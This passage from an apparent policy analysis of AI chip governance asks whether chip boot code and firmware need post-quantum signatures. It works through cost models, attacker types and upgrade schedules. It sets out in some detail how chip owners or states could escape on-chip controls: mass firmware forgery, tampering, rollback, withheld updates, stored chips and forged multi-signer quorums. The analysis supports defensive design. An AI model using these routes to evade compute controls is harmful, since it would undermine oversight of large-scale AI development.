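Whether more immediate threats such as tampering should come first depends on how many chips an owner wants to free from the controls. The owner pays for most tampering chip by chip, but a forged firmware signature works on every chip that trusts the key, and the owner can install the forged firmware over a network without opening a server. If tampering costs c per chip and forgery costs F once, forgery is cheaper for any fleet larger than F/c.

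Suppose forgery takes a few days on a quantum computer and costs $20 million, which is only a guess. Tampering with today's servers might take a technician an hour for each group of eight chips, at a cost of $12.50 per chip. Tampering would be cheaper for any fleet of fewer than 1.6 million chips, so the weakest-link argument holds for nearly every cluster. But if a good enclosure raised the cost of tampering to $10,000 per chip, forgery would be cheaper for any fleet of more than 2,000 chips.

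The licensing design that puts thousands of tiny security blocks on each chip would make tampering much harder still. A chip could have 10,000 of them, according to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025). Each block controls an essential operation, such as routing data, and stops performing it unless it has recently received a valid licence. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. For 10,000 chips, that means at least 50 million precise alterations, which would take a hundred focused ion beams almost a year if each made one alteration a minute. An attacker who could forge the licence authority's signature would not need to alter the chips.

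Physical tampering may also leave evidence. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one in every thousand new devices. The sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one altered device if 1,000 had been altered, and a chance above 99 per cent if 5,000 had. Forged firmware, however, leaves the enclosure and circuits intact, so an inspector could examine every chip under a microscope and find nothing wrong.

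This reply is weaker when the attacker wants to free only one cluster. A small team could tamper with the servers holding all 2,400 smuggled chips in about four days, so the smuggler would gain nothing from a method that also worked on everyone else's chips. Aarne and Petrie note that a thief might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model, and that a few would be enough for some illicit fine-tuning. Forgery has an advantage when the attacker wants to break rules on developing large models, because that requires many compromised chips.

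Few actors would also own a capable quantum computer at first, and AI chips might not be their first target. *Quantum Computing in November 2026* (Heffernan, 2026), an article that promotes post-quantum software, reports an estimate by the company IonQ that each attempt to break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key would take 25.7 days. At that rate, one machine could attack at most 14 keys a year. Its owner might prefer to target military communications or cryptocurrency. The cryptocurrency market was still worth nearly $2 trillion after prices fell on 3 December, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Why the race is on to protect encryption from AI and quantum computers* (2026).

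However, a firmware signing key could justify one of those 14 places. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, the 150,000 chips that US officials approved for Tencent would be worth $4.5 billion. A state that owned them and wanted to train a forbidden model might well make their signing key one of its first targets. The need for secrecy is a better reason to expect delay. If a manufacturer found validly signed firmware that it had never approved, it would know that someone had stolen or broken its key. A state that was secretly reading its rivals' messages would hesitate to give them that warning.

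### A model with several routes

The weakest-link argument treats tampering as a route that is either open or closed. In practice, nobody knows in advance whether it will work against a particular chip. Let q be the probability that quantum forgery defeats the mechanism while it is needed, and r the probability that at least one other route does. If the two are independent, the chance of failure is

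1 − (1 − q)(1 − r).

Removing the quantum route reduces this to r, an improvement of q(1 − r), which is the chance that the quantum route is open and every other route is closed. The table shows results for a q of 10 per cent and for 37 per cent, the central estimate of the chance of a break during the nine years from design freeze to retirement.

| Chance that another route works | Chance of failure, q = 10% | After removing the quantum route | Improvement, q = 10% | Improvement, q = 37% |
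|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 90% | 1 point | 4 points |
| 50% | 55% | 50% | 5 points | 19 points |
| 10% | 19% | 10% | 9 points | 33 points |
| 1% | 11% | 1% | 10 points | 37 points |

Quantum resistance becomes more valuable as other defences improve. It is nearly worthless on a chip that almost anyone can tamper with, consistent with the weakest-link argument, but if the chip resists tampering nine times out of ten and q is 10 per cent, it removes almost half of the remaining risk. A government that pays for strong enclosures and regular inspections therefore has more reason to pay for post-quantum signatures too.

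The formula also shows when the money would do more good elsewhere. Suppose q is 10 per cent and other attacks succeed half the time. If the engineers who would have worked on post-quantum signatures could instead cut that success rate to 44 per cent, the benefit would be about the same. A modest advance in tamper protection would do better. But if other attacks succeed only 10 per cent of the time, the engineers would have to eliminate them to do as much good as quantum resistance would.

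Designers can also make an attacker defeat several defences at once. Petrie recommends mixing different kinds of security block on one chip, with some using quantum-resistant algorithms and others no cryptography. If 1,000 of a chip's 10,000 blocks were quantum-resistant, a forger would still have to tamper with those blocks on every chip. If forgery succeeds 10 per cent of the time and tampering 50 per cent, an attacker who needs both succeeds 5 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent if either is enough. However, Ansari thinks Petrie's allowance of about 40,000 transistors per block looks tight once designers add protection against side channels and induced faults.

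### Scale, detection, timing and dependence

Comparing attacks only by their probability of success leaves out how many chips each one frees. Suppose tampering succeeds half the time but frees only 5 per cent of a country's chips, while forgery succeeds 10 per cent of the time and frees 40 per cent, including any the owner has already tampered with. The expected share of freed chips is then 6.25 per cent. Preventing all tampering would reduce it to 4 per cent, and preventing forgery would reduce it to 2.5 per cent. Forgery does more damage in this example, despite succeeding less often, because it frees so many more chips. These figures are illustrative, and someone who expects tampering to free whole clusters would reach the opposite result.

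A government can punish a violation it discovers, or shut down the chips involved, so for a cheat who wants to stay hidden, r should count only attacks that inspectors would miss. Better inspections therefore reduce r even if they don't make tampering harder, and a lower r makes preventing forgery more valuable.

A verifier may sometimes catch forged firmware as well. Some chips derive their identity key from a secret combined with a hash of their firmware, so altered firmware would produce a different key. The attacker could break one more signing key to forge a manufacturer's certificate for the new key, but the forged certificate would fail if the verifier kept its own list of every genuine chip's public key. The list would not help if the firmware was meant to enforce a limit on the chip itself, because the owner could stop sending reports and keep computing.

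Timing favours work on present threats. An owner who can tamper with a chip on delivery can misuse it for its whole life. At the central rate of 5 per cent a year, only about 24 per cent of the chips' working time would come after a break. But a manufacturer can often end a firmware exploit within weeks by releasing a signed update. It cannot do that after an attacker breaks the key that approves updates, because the attacker can then sign new firmware too.

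The routes of attack are also unlikely to be independent. The same AI system might find both flaws in firmware and a faster way to break elliptic curves. Suppose other attacks work 80 per cent of the time, instead of 50, when forgery becomes possible. With q at 10 per cent, preventing forgery would then reduce the chance of failure by 2 percentage points instead of 5. People who expect AI to make every kind of attack easier therefore have reason to doubt that post-quantum signatures would bring their full benefit.

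### Which attackers would benefit from forgery

Ansari divides attackers into commercial companies, well-funded groups outside government, and states. He argues that protection should make cheating more expensive than compliance for the first two, and make tampering by states leave evidence that inspectors can find. Forgery could defeat both aims, but some attackers have much easier options.

| Attacker | Chips needed | Concern about discovery | Easier route than forgery | What forgery would add |
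|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggler | Hundreds or thousands | High until the chips are delivered | Diversion, then tampering or silence | Little, unless someone sells forged firmware |
| Company evading limits | One large cluster | High, because staff may report it | Firmware flaws or splitting up training runs | A method that needs few employees |
| State secretly breaking a treaty | Tens of thousands or more | High | A backdoor added during design or manufacture | Freedom for a whole fleet, with intact enclosures |
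| State openly leaving a treaty | Possibly all it owns | None | Mass tampering | Speed |
| State that distrusts the manufacturer's government | Its own fleet, or a rival's to sabotage | Varies | Refusing the chips or making its own | Power to override another country's approval |

Smugglers will probably never own a quantum computer, but they might be able to use firmware forged by someone who does, because anyone can copy the file once it has been signed. A state that sold the file would reveal that it could forge signatures, so an early owner of a quantum computer would probably keep the file private. A smuggler can also let a chip stop responding to location checks if nothing on the chip forces it to respond.

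A company would find forging licences attractive because it involves fewer people than opening thousands of servers, which reduces the risk of a whistleblower. The company would still need access to a quantum computer, unless a mathematical discovery broke the cryptography instead. AI companies may be among the first to make such a discovery, since the discoveries that alarmed US agencies in December came from them. One of these companies, which usage limits would restrict, might be able to forge its own licences before regulators knew that anyone could.

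Forgery matters most for a state that wants to break a treaty secretly. Such a state can afford to build a quantum computer, or can steal access to one, and it has to free enough chips for a large training run. Tampering with that many chips individually would be slow and easy to detect, and Ansari considers it economically implausible even for a highly capable state to alter thousands this way. He sees supply-chain compromise as the more serious threat, but a state has to arrange that before the chips are made. It could use a forged signature to free chips that had already passed every inspection on the way to its data centres.

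A state that leaves a treaty openly does not mind leaving evidence, but it does want to unlock its chips quickly. If that takes months, other countries can respond with sanctions or training runs of their own. But a state that has secretly broken the firmware key in advance can unlock all its chips in the time it takes to install an update, and strong enclosures would not slow it down.

Whether post-quantum signatures protect a state that distrusts the manufacturer's government depends on who approves the firmware. If the manufacturer alone signs it, that government can order the company to approve a harmful update, and post-quantum signatures offer no protection. In Petrie and Aarne's design, several parties have to approve each update. Suppose an update needs three signatures out of five, and the United States and an ally hold two of the keys. A US agency with a quantum computer could forge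 the third signature and use the update to impose new restrictions on the other state's chips or sabotage them, as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges.

The distrustful state might ask for a second security processor, built by its own bloc, which would have to agree with the first. Aarne and Petrie think even doubling the security overhead, from 5 to 10 per cent, would not ruin such a plan. But both processors would accept the same forged approval if they relied on the same breakable algorithm. A country that expected its rival to have the first quantum computer would have good reason to insist on post-quantum signatures before joining. It might also want a say in choosing the algorithm. Aarne and Petrie note speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two earlier US encryption standards.

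### Urgency and irreversibility

Defences against later threats sometimes have to be chosen before defences against more immediate ones. A data-centre operator can install cameras after the chips arrive, and a manufacturer can repair many firmware flaws years after a sale. But fixed boot code has to be right before manufacture, so defending it against a threat expected in 2035 may require a decision in 2026.

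The NSA's December guidance reflects this difference. Its immediate actions include prioritizing quantum-resistant firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The agency warned that buying equipment without this protection could "require costly hardware replacement", The Block reports. O'Gara and colleagues similarly argue that research on chip governance mechanisms "cannot be purely reactive", because hardware takes so long to develop and reach the market.

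The NSA recommends isolating and monitoring systems that agencies cannot fix immediately, according to CBS News. This is sensible when the owner wants to keep attackers out, but much less useful to a regulator who suspects the owner, because isolating a data centre makes it easier to run forbidden software there undetected. Inspectors would have to monitor the site themselves.

A designer comparing two tasks should also consider whether each can be done later. If a team can install cameras later but can add a post-quantum signature check only now, it should compare the loss from late cameras with the loss from never having the check. Suppose tampering would succeed half the time without cameras, and the cameras arrive six months into a chip's five-year life. The expected loss is half of 10 per cent, or 5 per cent, of the chip's working time. Leaving out the signature check could lose 12 per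 cent, because 24 per cent of working time would come after a break and other routes of attack would be closed half the time. At a 2 per cent yearly rate, that loss falls to 5 per cent, the same as for late cameras. Both calculations assume that the attacker strikes as soon as possible, which is more plausible for tampering than for an early quantum computer.

The same reasoning applies to some protections against present attacks. Manufacturers cannot add fault detectors to a finished chip or redesign its memory encryption, and an owner could exploit gaps in either from the first day. These features compete with post-quantum boot code for engineers' time before the design freeze. If that time runs short and attackers are likely to exploit the gaps, designers should fix them first. Cameras, seals and inspection schedules can wait a few months, so they are a poor reason to leave out quantum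 resistance.

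## What can be upgraded after a chip is made

A manufacturer can move a chip's firmware to post-quantum signatures years after the sale, and a regulator can do the same with its servers. Nobody can change the chip's fixed boot code, which decides what firmware the chip will run. If that code checks only RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, an owner who can forge them can undo most later improvements. A chip can create a new identity key at any time, but the manufacturer has to register the key before the break date to be sure it belongs to a genuine chip. The fourth premise, that nobody could repair the mechanism cheaply afterwards, is therefore true of only some parts of a chip.

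### Parts fixed at manufacture

The boot code sits in read-only memory, which is part of the physical pattern of the silicon, so changing it means making a new chip. Some chips can apply small patches from one-time fuses, but these usually correct a few instructions, whereas a signature check takes several kilobytes of code. Designers could put the boot code in rewritable memory instead, but the chip would still need a fixed component to control who may rewrite it. On a mailing list for cryptographers, Ounsworth (2025, *Post-Quantum Cryptography*) suggested the name "Trust-Now-Forge-Later" for cases like this, where manufacturers choose the trusted keys at the factory and cannot update them in the field.

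Many chips store only a hash of the manufacturer's public key. The hash is kept in fuses, tiny links that the factory or the chip itself can burn to permanently change a 0 to a 1. The firmware file includes the full key, and the boot code hashes that key and compares the result with the stored hash before checking the signature. Designers often leave spare slots so that the manufacturer can retire a stolen key and burn in the hash of a new one. Spare slots would have helped MSI after its keys leaked in 2023.

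Spare slots for key hashes are much less help against a quantum computer. A hash has the same length whatever kind of key it comes from, so a spare slot could hold the hash of a post-quantum key that didn't exist when the factory made the chip. But boot code that can only do RSA arithmetic could not check a signature made with that key.

Fuses are more useful if the fixed boot code can check both classical and post-quantum signatures, because burning one fuse can then permanently disable the classical check. Until someone burns that fuse, boot code that accepts either signature is only as strong as the weaker algorithm, and an owner who hopes to cheat has no reason to burn it. Requiring both signatures from the start, or burning the fuse at the factory, is safer.

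Cryptographic accelerators, circuits that do one kind of calculation quickly, cannot be changed either. A circuit built for elliptic curves is little use for lattice-based signatures, so firmware would have to do the new calculations on a general-purpose processor, which is slower. The delay hardly matters for most governance functions, such as an hourly location check that needs only one signature each time.

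In *flexHEG*, a talk on what such hardware should be able to do, Dalrymple (2025), an AI safety researcher better known as davidad, advised designers to put their best post-quantum accelerator in security modules that run "at line speed", or fast enough to keep up with the data passing through them. He said they might need it before the hardware's lifetime is up. He did not say when quantum computers might break current cryptography or estimate the cost.

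His reasoning is sound for the kind of module he described, since nobody can add a missing circuit later, but it does not extend to every mechanism. He also wants the rules on a chip to be updatable about every ten minutes, but that alone would not require an accelerator. If each update had five signatures and the processor took a full second to check each one, checking would take less than 1 per cent of its time. An accelerator matters if chips have to sign or check a steady stream of messages to one another. Fixed circuits are a bigger problem in the licensing design with thousands of tiny security blocks, because those blocks have no firmware that could take over the job.

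### Parts that can change

The manufacturer can replace signature algorithms implemented in firmware, including those that check licences and sign usage reports. The main technical limit is space. An ML-DSA-87 signature, the strongest version of ML-DSA, is 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for a signature on a 384-bit elliptic curve. If the designers reserved only a few hundred bytes for a signature, or gave the security processor barely enough memory for its current work, the new algorithm may not fit.

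NIST's definition of cryptographic agility covers hardware as well as software, so a chip whose boot code supports only RSA is not agile, even if the manufacturer can quickly rewrite all its firmware.

The verifier's servers are ordinary computers, so the regulator can update them at any time. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that the NSA considers server upgrades one of the quickest ways to reduce exposure, because they often need only a change of settings. But the servers must keep accepting the old signature scheme for as long as the regulator wants reports from chips that cannot use a new one. If they still accept it once a quantum computer can break it, a forger can impersonate an old chip.

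Even replaceable keys can take a long time to replace. Secure Boot on personal computers uses several lists, including lists of approved and revoked keys, and a separate key must authorise changes to them. Microsoft's original certificates for the system date from 2011 and began to expire in 2026. In an April presentation, the UEFI Forum (2026), the industry body that maintains the standard, included a goal in its post-quantum plan to fix the difficulties of replacing those keys.

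### How a later upgrade would work

Suppose a chip has boot code that checks only RSA signatures, and in 2032 its manufacturer decides to make it as resistant to quantum attacks as possible.

1. The manufacturer creates a post-quantum signing key and writes new firmware that contains the matching public key and the code to check its signatures.
2. It signs this firmware with the old RSA key, because the boot code will not accept anything else.
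3. The owner installs the firmware. The boot code checks the RSA signature and runs it.
4. The new firmware raises the version number stored in the chip, so the boot code will refuse earlier releases. Otherwise the owner could reinstall a genuine old version that still accepts RSA signatures on licences.
5. From then on, the new firmware requires post-quantum signatures on licences, rules and any software it loads.
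6. The chip creates a post-quantum identity key, which the manufacturer registers.

The sequence depends on the RSA signature in step 2. After the break date, that signature no longer proves that the firmware came from the manufacturer. The owner could install forged firmware before the genuine update arrived, and the forged version could report that the update had succeeded. The manufacturer therefore has to upgrade every chip before that date.

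Upgrading the firmware could take a couple of years. If writing and testing it took twelve months, getting it approved took three and installing it across the fleet took nine, the manufacturer would have to start by mid-2032 to finish before a break in mid-2034. At the central rate of 5 per cent a year, there is about a 10 per cent chance that the break will come during a given two-year upgrade. A manufacturer that waits for proof of a break will be too late, and it will get no proof from an attacker who breaks the key secretly.

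Some chips will miss the deadline because they are in storage, in an isolated data centre or in the hands of a smuggler. If 5 per cent of the 150,000 chips approved for Tencent did not get the update, 7,500 would be left without it. At the H200 performance assumed earlier, those chips together could reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 39 days.

### The old check that remains

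Even if every chip gets the upgrade in time, the boot code still checks only the RSA signature. Once RSA is broken, a forger can write firmware that skips all post-quantum checks and sign it with the recovered RSA key, and the boot code will run it. Rollback protection doesn't help, because the forger can give the firmware a higher version number than the genuine release. The forged firmware could also raise the chip's stored version number to its maximum, after which the chip would reject every future release from the manufacturer.

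The upgrade still protects the owner against outsiders. A hacker who reaches the chip over a network has to get past the running firmware, which now installs only code with a post-quantum signature. But the owner can bypass that firmware by using a cheap tool to write directly to the memory chip where it is stored. Some AI chips also load part of their firmware from the host computer each time they start, so the owner can supply a different file.

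A strong enclosure would make it harder for a chip's owner to load firmware with a forged signature. If the chip loads firmware only from memory inside the enclosure, the owner has to break into each enclosure first, as with ordinary tampering. This is a reasonable fallback for chips with old boot code, although it removes one of the main reasons for using signatures, namely that they should hold even when the enclosure fails.

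A chip's evidence about itself can also remain trustworthy if the chip derives its identity key from a permanent secret and a hash of its firmware, because forged firmware gets a different key. If the verifier had already registered the chip's genuine post-quantum key, the forged firmware could not give a valid response to a location check. This works only if the boot code makes the permanent secret inaccessible before any firmware starts.

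Usage reports are harder to protect this way. An owner could train a model for a week with forged firmware, restart the chip with the genuine version and send a correctly signed report that left out that week's work. To catch this, the verifier would have to notice that the chip had sent no reports that week. This method does not protect limits enforced on the chip at all.

### Registering a new identity key

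A new identity key is useful only if the verifier knows which chip holds it. The manufacturer's server starts registering the key by sending the chip a random number. The chip returns that number with its new public key, and signs the message with its old key to show that it is a known chip and with its new key to show that it holds the matching private key. The server checks both signatures, then issues a certificate for the new key, signed with the manufacturer's post-quantum key.

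At one chip a second, a server could register 150,000 chips in under two days. The manufacturer would also need a post-quantum certificate authority, the system that issues and signs certificates. In slides on NSA policy, Stern (2025) listed setting one up among the steps organisations could already take.

Once quantum computers can break a chip's old key, a signature made with that key no longer proves that a request came from the chip. A forger could work out the secret key from the public key, create a new post-quantum key on a laptop, and use the old key to sign a request to register the new one. The server would then issue the laptop a certificate that no quantum computer could forge, and it would stay valid until someone noticed and revoked it. If the server accepted requests signed only by old keys on a list of genuine chips, the forger would have to break those keys one at a time,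 which might take minutes or days each, depending on the quantum computer.

Registering a chip after the break therefore requires some other proof of its identity. An inspector could visit the data centre and connect to each chip directly, but would still have to confirm that the chip was running genuine firmware. If the manufacturer had kept a copy of each chip's unique secret, it could verify the chip's identity with symmetric cryptography, but anyone who stole the copies could impersonate the chips.

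Recording a post-quantum public key when the factory tests each chip would avoid the need to register one later. Few parts of quantum resistance are so much easier to add at the factory than afterwards. The chip would not need to use the key until a firmware update years later. The record needs only a 32-byte hash of the key, so the hashes for a million chips would total 32 megabytes. The designers would have to choose an algorithm in advance and give the chip a permanent secret for deriving the key, but they could add the code that signs reports later.

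### Owners who refuse the update

Ordinary security updates protect the owner, so most owners eventually install them. In chip governance, an owner who wants to cheat benefits from a weak chip. Refusing an update has almost no downside for that owner before the chip's cryptography is broken, and could let them forge licences afterwards. Honest owners may also have reasons to refuse. An update can interrupt a training run, and a foreign government might suspect that the update contains a way to spy on its data centres or shut them down.

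A regulator can reject reports from chips that run old firmware. This works if failing to submit an acceptable report has consequences, such as a cloud company losing its right to buy more chips. It has little effect on smugglers, or on a state that has already bought all the chips it wants. A mechanism that only reports location also cannot force anyone to update, and Huizenga's version of the Chip Security Act does not direct the government to require a kill switch.

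Licences put stronger pressure on owners to upgrade. Petrie and Aarne suggest granting them only to owners who have shown that they followed the rules, and the regulator could also require the upgrade. If each licence lasted 90 days, every chip without the upgrade would slow down or stop within 90 days of the regulator ending licences for old firmware.

This depends on how the licence measures use. If it permits a fixed number of operations, an owner can leave the chip idle and save the operations for later. If it expires on a date, the chip needs a clock that the owner cannot set back or stop. This may be why accurate timekeeping is among flexHEG's design goals.

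Owners also keep their chips after the licences expire. An owner whose licences ran out in 2033 could store the chips until the signature scheme was broken in 2034, then forge a licence or new firmware. The chips would be older but still useful for some work. A regulator would have to keep track of chips that had stopped requesting licences, as it would with chips that had no licensing mechanism, and inspect or buy back any large group of them.

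Designers can reduce the need for owners' cooperation by setting the deadline before sale. The original firmware could accept licences with old signatures only until, say, the end of 2031. After that, no licence could unlock the chip of an owner who had refused the post-quantum update. This would be a strong incentive to update if the chip's boot code checked post-quantum signatures. With RSA-only boot code, the incentive would last until RSA was broken, when the owner could replace the firmware that contained the deadline.

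### Updates that need several signers

FlexHEG already requires several parties to approve each change to a chip's rules. Petrie and Aarne would let different kinds of update require different signers or depend on other conditions. An update could also change the rules for accepting later updates.

Dalrymple describes the same feature as "a quorum to change the quorum" (a quorum is the minimum number of signers needed). He suggests that one government or a few might control a mechanism at first, with control later passing to a wider international group without new hardware. He also wants updates to be able to rule out certain future policies permanently, so that the signers can make promises they cannot break.

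Signers could use this process for much of a post-quantum upgrade. Suppose an update needs signatures from three of five parties. Each party would create a post-quantum key, and three of them would use their old keys to approve an update that replaced the list of old keys with a list of the new ones. The chips would then ignore the old keys. The signers would have to do this before anyone could forge the old signatures, because a forger who could produce three of them could install a list of only their own keys. If the forger also used the feature that permanently restricts future policies, the real signers might never regain control.

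The parties may find it hard to agree on an upgrade. If three of the five must sign, any three can block it by refusing. If all five had to sign, a single party could block it, and a state that expected to have the first quantum computer would have a motive to do so. A higher threshold protects better against a harmful update but makes an urgent one harder to pass.

Since an update can depend on conditions, the parties could write their original agreement so that the chips reject old keys after a certain date. If the parties hadn't approved new keys by then, the rules could no longer be changed. That would give every party a reason to agree on new keys in time, unless one of them preferred frozen rules.

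Registering new identity keys is difficult in isolated data centres. Dalrymple wants flexHEG to work at sites where data can physically flow in but not out, so that dangerous AI systems or secrets can't escape. Such a site could receive new rules by broadcast, but registering a new identity key requires the chip to send its public key out. Someone would have to carry the public keys out by hand, under inspection, unless the factory had already recorded them.

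None of this applies to the boot code, which is fixed in the chip. If that code runs any firmware with a valid signature from the old scheme, someone who can forge that signature can replace the firmware that counts the votes.

### The NSA's advisory

On 2 December 2026 the NSA published the advisory *Immediate Actions to Push Toward Post-Quantum* and a press release. Both address national security systems, which handle sensitive military and intelligence work, and iTnews reports that the advisory is also aimed at defence contractors. They were not written for AI chip governance and do not bind a chipmaker selling to a commercial cloud company.

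The advisory's six steps begin with an inventory of the cryptography an organisation uses, according to the R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026). iTnews reports that organisations also need post-quantum certificate authorities and roots of trust, and should then reissue certificates and re-sign their software and firmware with the new algorithms. The agency warned them not to leave the old settings switched on afterwards. A chip designer would make the same mistake by letting boot code accept both old and new signatures.

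The NSA checklist that prioritizes firmware signatures and roots of trust also says that systems should have enough processing power and memory to support future algorithms, and that plans for equipment already in use should include replacing hardware where necessary, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In their joint statement the same day, the agencies promised better coordination with semiconductor manufacturers, among others, The Block reports.

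The advice on roots of trust is older than the discoveries that prompted the December warning. Entrust's *NSA Announces Update to Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0* (2024) quotes an NSA document saying that even a system designed for agility may need a quantum-resistant root of trust years before the rest of the system is upgraded. Stern's slides advised buyers to make sure that all new hardware could at least be upgraded to full quantum resistance, and said this would probably require a quantum-resistant signature for the root of trust. An undated presentation from the National Cryptologic Foundation explained that the root has to stay secure for the life of the hardware, and that for many systems this could easily mean starting a decade ahead.

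The NSA has spent decades securing hardware, so its position is good evidence about how hardware fails, but weaker evidence about what an AI chip designer should give up for quantum resistance. Military equipment often stays in service much longer than an AI chip, and its owners want it to be secure and can be ordered to replace it. ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* reports that old national security systems that cannot run quantum-resistant algorithms face removal by 2030. A chip regulator cannot order a foreign state's data centre to replace its chips, so it has less reason than the NSA to count on replacement.

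The advice may still affect AI chips through purchasing. According to Otto, new national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Chipmakers are unlikely to want to make separate chips for government and commercial customers, so a rule written for the military could also put post-quantum boot code in commercial chips.

### The case for waiting

A designer might prefer to wait because better algorithms may come along. That is a good reason to leave licences and usage reports to firmware, where another update can correct a poor choice. It doesn't justify putting only RSA in fixed boot code, because that also commits the chip to an algorithm, and RSA has a known weakness. The cryptographer Daniele Micciancio made a similar point after Anthropic published its lattice result. The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven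 Encryption Concerns* reports his warning that companies that stop their migrations would be left with older methods such as RSA, which take far fewer quantum resources to break.

Chips also have short working lives at the frontier of AI. Petrie and Aarne cite an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI suggesting that an old generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one launches. If designers left quantum resistance out of one generation, they could add it to the next and wait for developers to replace the older chips.

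Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a feature to all the leading chip designs could take one to four years, which makes 3.7 to 7.9 years in total before chips with the feature displace the others. At the central rate, the chance of a break during that time is between 17 and 33 per cent. A chipmaker that waited for clear signs of a capable quantum computer would need to see them four to eight years before a break. Replacement cycles therefore help if designers have already committed to adding post-quantum boot code to the next generation, but they are not much use as an emergency plan.

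Replaceable modules are the best argument for waiting. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the Guarantee Processor, instead of being built into the AI chip, could plug into a spare slot in the server or replace the network card or the small controller that manages the hardware. In their preferred design, it sits in the path of data entering and leaving the chip and can check a workload without trusting the chip's internal operation. If such a module had outdated boot code, its maker could build a new one and leave the much more expensive AI chip in place, even if the chip's own firmware could be forged.

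Someone would still have to replace the module before the cryptography is broken and make sure the owner stopped using the old one. Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker may find it easier to separate an added module from the chip than a built-in one. The remedy is to enclose both, but technicians must then open the enclosure to replace the module, probably with inspectors watching. This would be manageable for a few large data centres under a treaty, but for chips scattered among hundreds of export customers, it would probably cost more than putting the right boot code in the module from the start.

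### Which functions can wait

Whether a function can be upgraded after the chip is made depends on what would have to approve the change. The table applies this to a chip whose design is frozen at the start of 2027 and which is sold in 2029 and 2030. It assumes that quantum computers break current cryptography in mid-2034 and that an upgrade takes two years.

| Part | Can it change in the field? | Main limit | Latest time to act |
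|---|---|---|---|
| Boot code in read-only memory | No | It is part of the silicon | Design freeze, start of 2027 |
| Key hashes in fuses | Once, if there are spare slots | The boot code must know the new algorithm | Design freeze for the layout; mid-2034 to switch off an old check |
| Cryptographic accelerators | No, though firmware can do the same work slowly | Speed | Design freeze, if the mechanism handles signatures at line speed |
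| Device identity keys and certificates | Yes | A trusted key must vouch for the new one | Manufacture in 2029–2030 for a factory record; otherwise mid-2034 |
| Firmware, including licence checks and reports | Yes | Memory and the owner's cooperation | Start by mid-2032, finish by mid-2034 |
| Verifier's servers | Yes | Old chips may need old algorithms | Autumn 2033, when the firmware reaches customers |

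Nobody will know the break date in advance, so the 2032 and 2034 entries are the most likely to be wrong. Designers can make them matter less by including post-quantum boot code, enough spare memory for larger signatures and a factory record of a post-quantum identity key. Most designs can then leave licences, reports and changes of signers to later firmware. But if a design checks licences in fixed circuits, its designers have to choose the algorithm for those circuits when they settle the boot code.

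## The cost of quantum resistance and the risk of the wrong algorithm

Quantum-resistant signatures take up negligible silicon on an AI chip with a single security processor. Engineers' time and outside review cost more than the silicon, and delaying the chip would cost far more than either. Manufacturers will probably do much of the work anyway to keep government customers. Recent attacks on lattice cryptography are a good reason to use hash-based signatures in fixed boot code and lattice-based ones only where a firmware update can replace them, but they are not a reason to stay with RSA.

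### Signature sizes and silicon

Post-quantum signatures are much larger than elliptic-curve ones. The table lists sizes in bytes from the published standards, with ML-DSA and SLH-DSA at their highest security levels.

| Algorithm | Public key | Signature | Signatures per key |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 (elliptic curve) | 96 | 96 | No practical limit |
| LMS, compact setting with 32-byte hashes | 56 | 1,772 | 1,048,576 |
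| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | No practical limit |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 64 | 29,792 | No practical limit |

In *A survey of post-quantum cryptographic chips*, Zhu and Liu (2026) consider specialised circuits necessary for smart cards, sensors and other devices with little memory or power. An AI chip has enough of both. Even the SLH-DSA signature would add only 0.3 per cent to a ten-megabyte firmware file.

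The circuits are small too. Suppose a lattice accelerator needs a million logic gates, which is probably an overestimate for a design without heavy protection against side channels. At four transistors per gate, that is 4 million transistors, and 64 kilobytes of working memory would take about 3 million more. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have 208 billion transistors, so the accelerator and its memory would add about 0.003 per cent. Lattice key exchange and lattice signatures use the same kind of polynomial multiplication, so one accelerator can serve both. A hash-based check needs even less added circuitry, because the chip already has to hash its firmware.

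Post-quantum circuitry takes up a large share of a chip only when a design repeats it many times. The licensing scheme with 10,000 tiny security blocks would need 40 billion transistors, or 19 per cent of a Blackwell chip, if every block had its own lattice accelerator. Hash-based signatures would need fewer, but a compact circuit for one hash function takes roughly 10,000 gates, which would use up all 40,000 transistors that Petrie allows for each block.

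### Checking firmware at boot

Firmware verification is the easiest use for a post-quantum signature. The chip verifies its firmware once each time it starts, and the calculation uses only a public key, so there is no secret to leak.

LMS shows how little work is involved. The signer makes a one-time key by choosing 34 secret numbers and hashing each one 255 times in a row to form a chain. The public part of the key comes from the last value in each chain. To sign a firmware release, the signer hashes it and splits the result into 32 bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. If the first byte is 200, the signature includes the value 200 steps along the first chain. The chip hashes this value 55 more times and checks that it reaches the end of the chain. A hash tree combines about a million of these one-time keys under the single 56-byte public key in the table.

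On average, the chip performs about 4,300 hashes. A simple circuit that takes 65 clock cycles per hash and runs at 500 megahertz would finish them in under a millisecond. ML-DSA takes a few million cycles on a small embedded processor, which is perhaps ten milliseconds. AI servers take far longer to start, so nobody would notice either delay.

The two remaining chains in an LMS signature hold a checksum that prevents forgery. Anyone can hash forwards along a chain, so without the checksum a forger could turn a 200 into a 201. Raising any of the 32 numbers lowers the checksum, and to match the lower checksum the forger would have to go backwards along a chain, which the hash function prevents.

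This protection fails if the signer uses a one-time key twice. Suppose the first number is 200 in one release and 40 in another. The forger then has the value at step 40 and can sign any number from 40 upwards. The same is true of the other chains, including those for the checksum, so the forger only has to add meaningless bytes to malicious firmware until all 34 numbers are ones they can sign. By a rough calculation, this takes around 2⁴⁰ tries for the setting in the table, which one graphics card can do in minutes.

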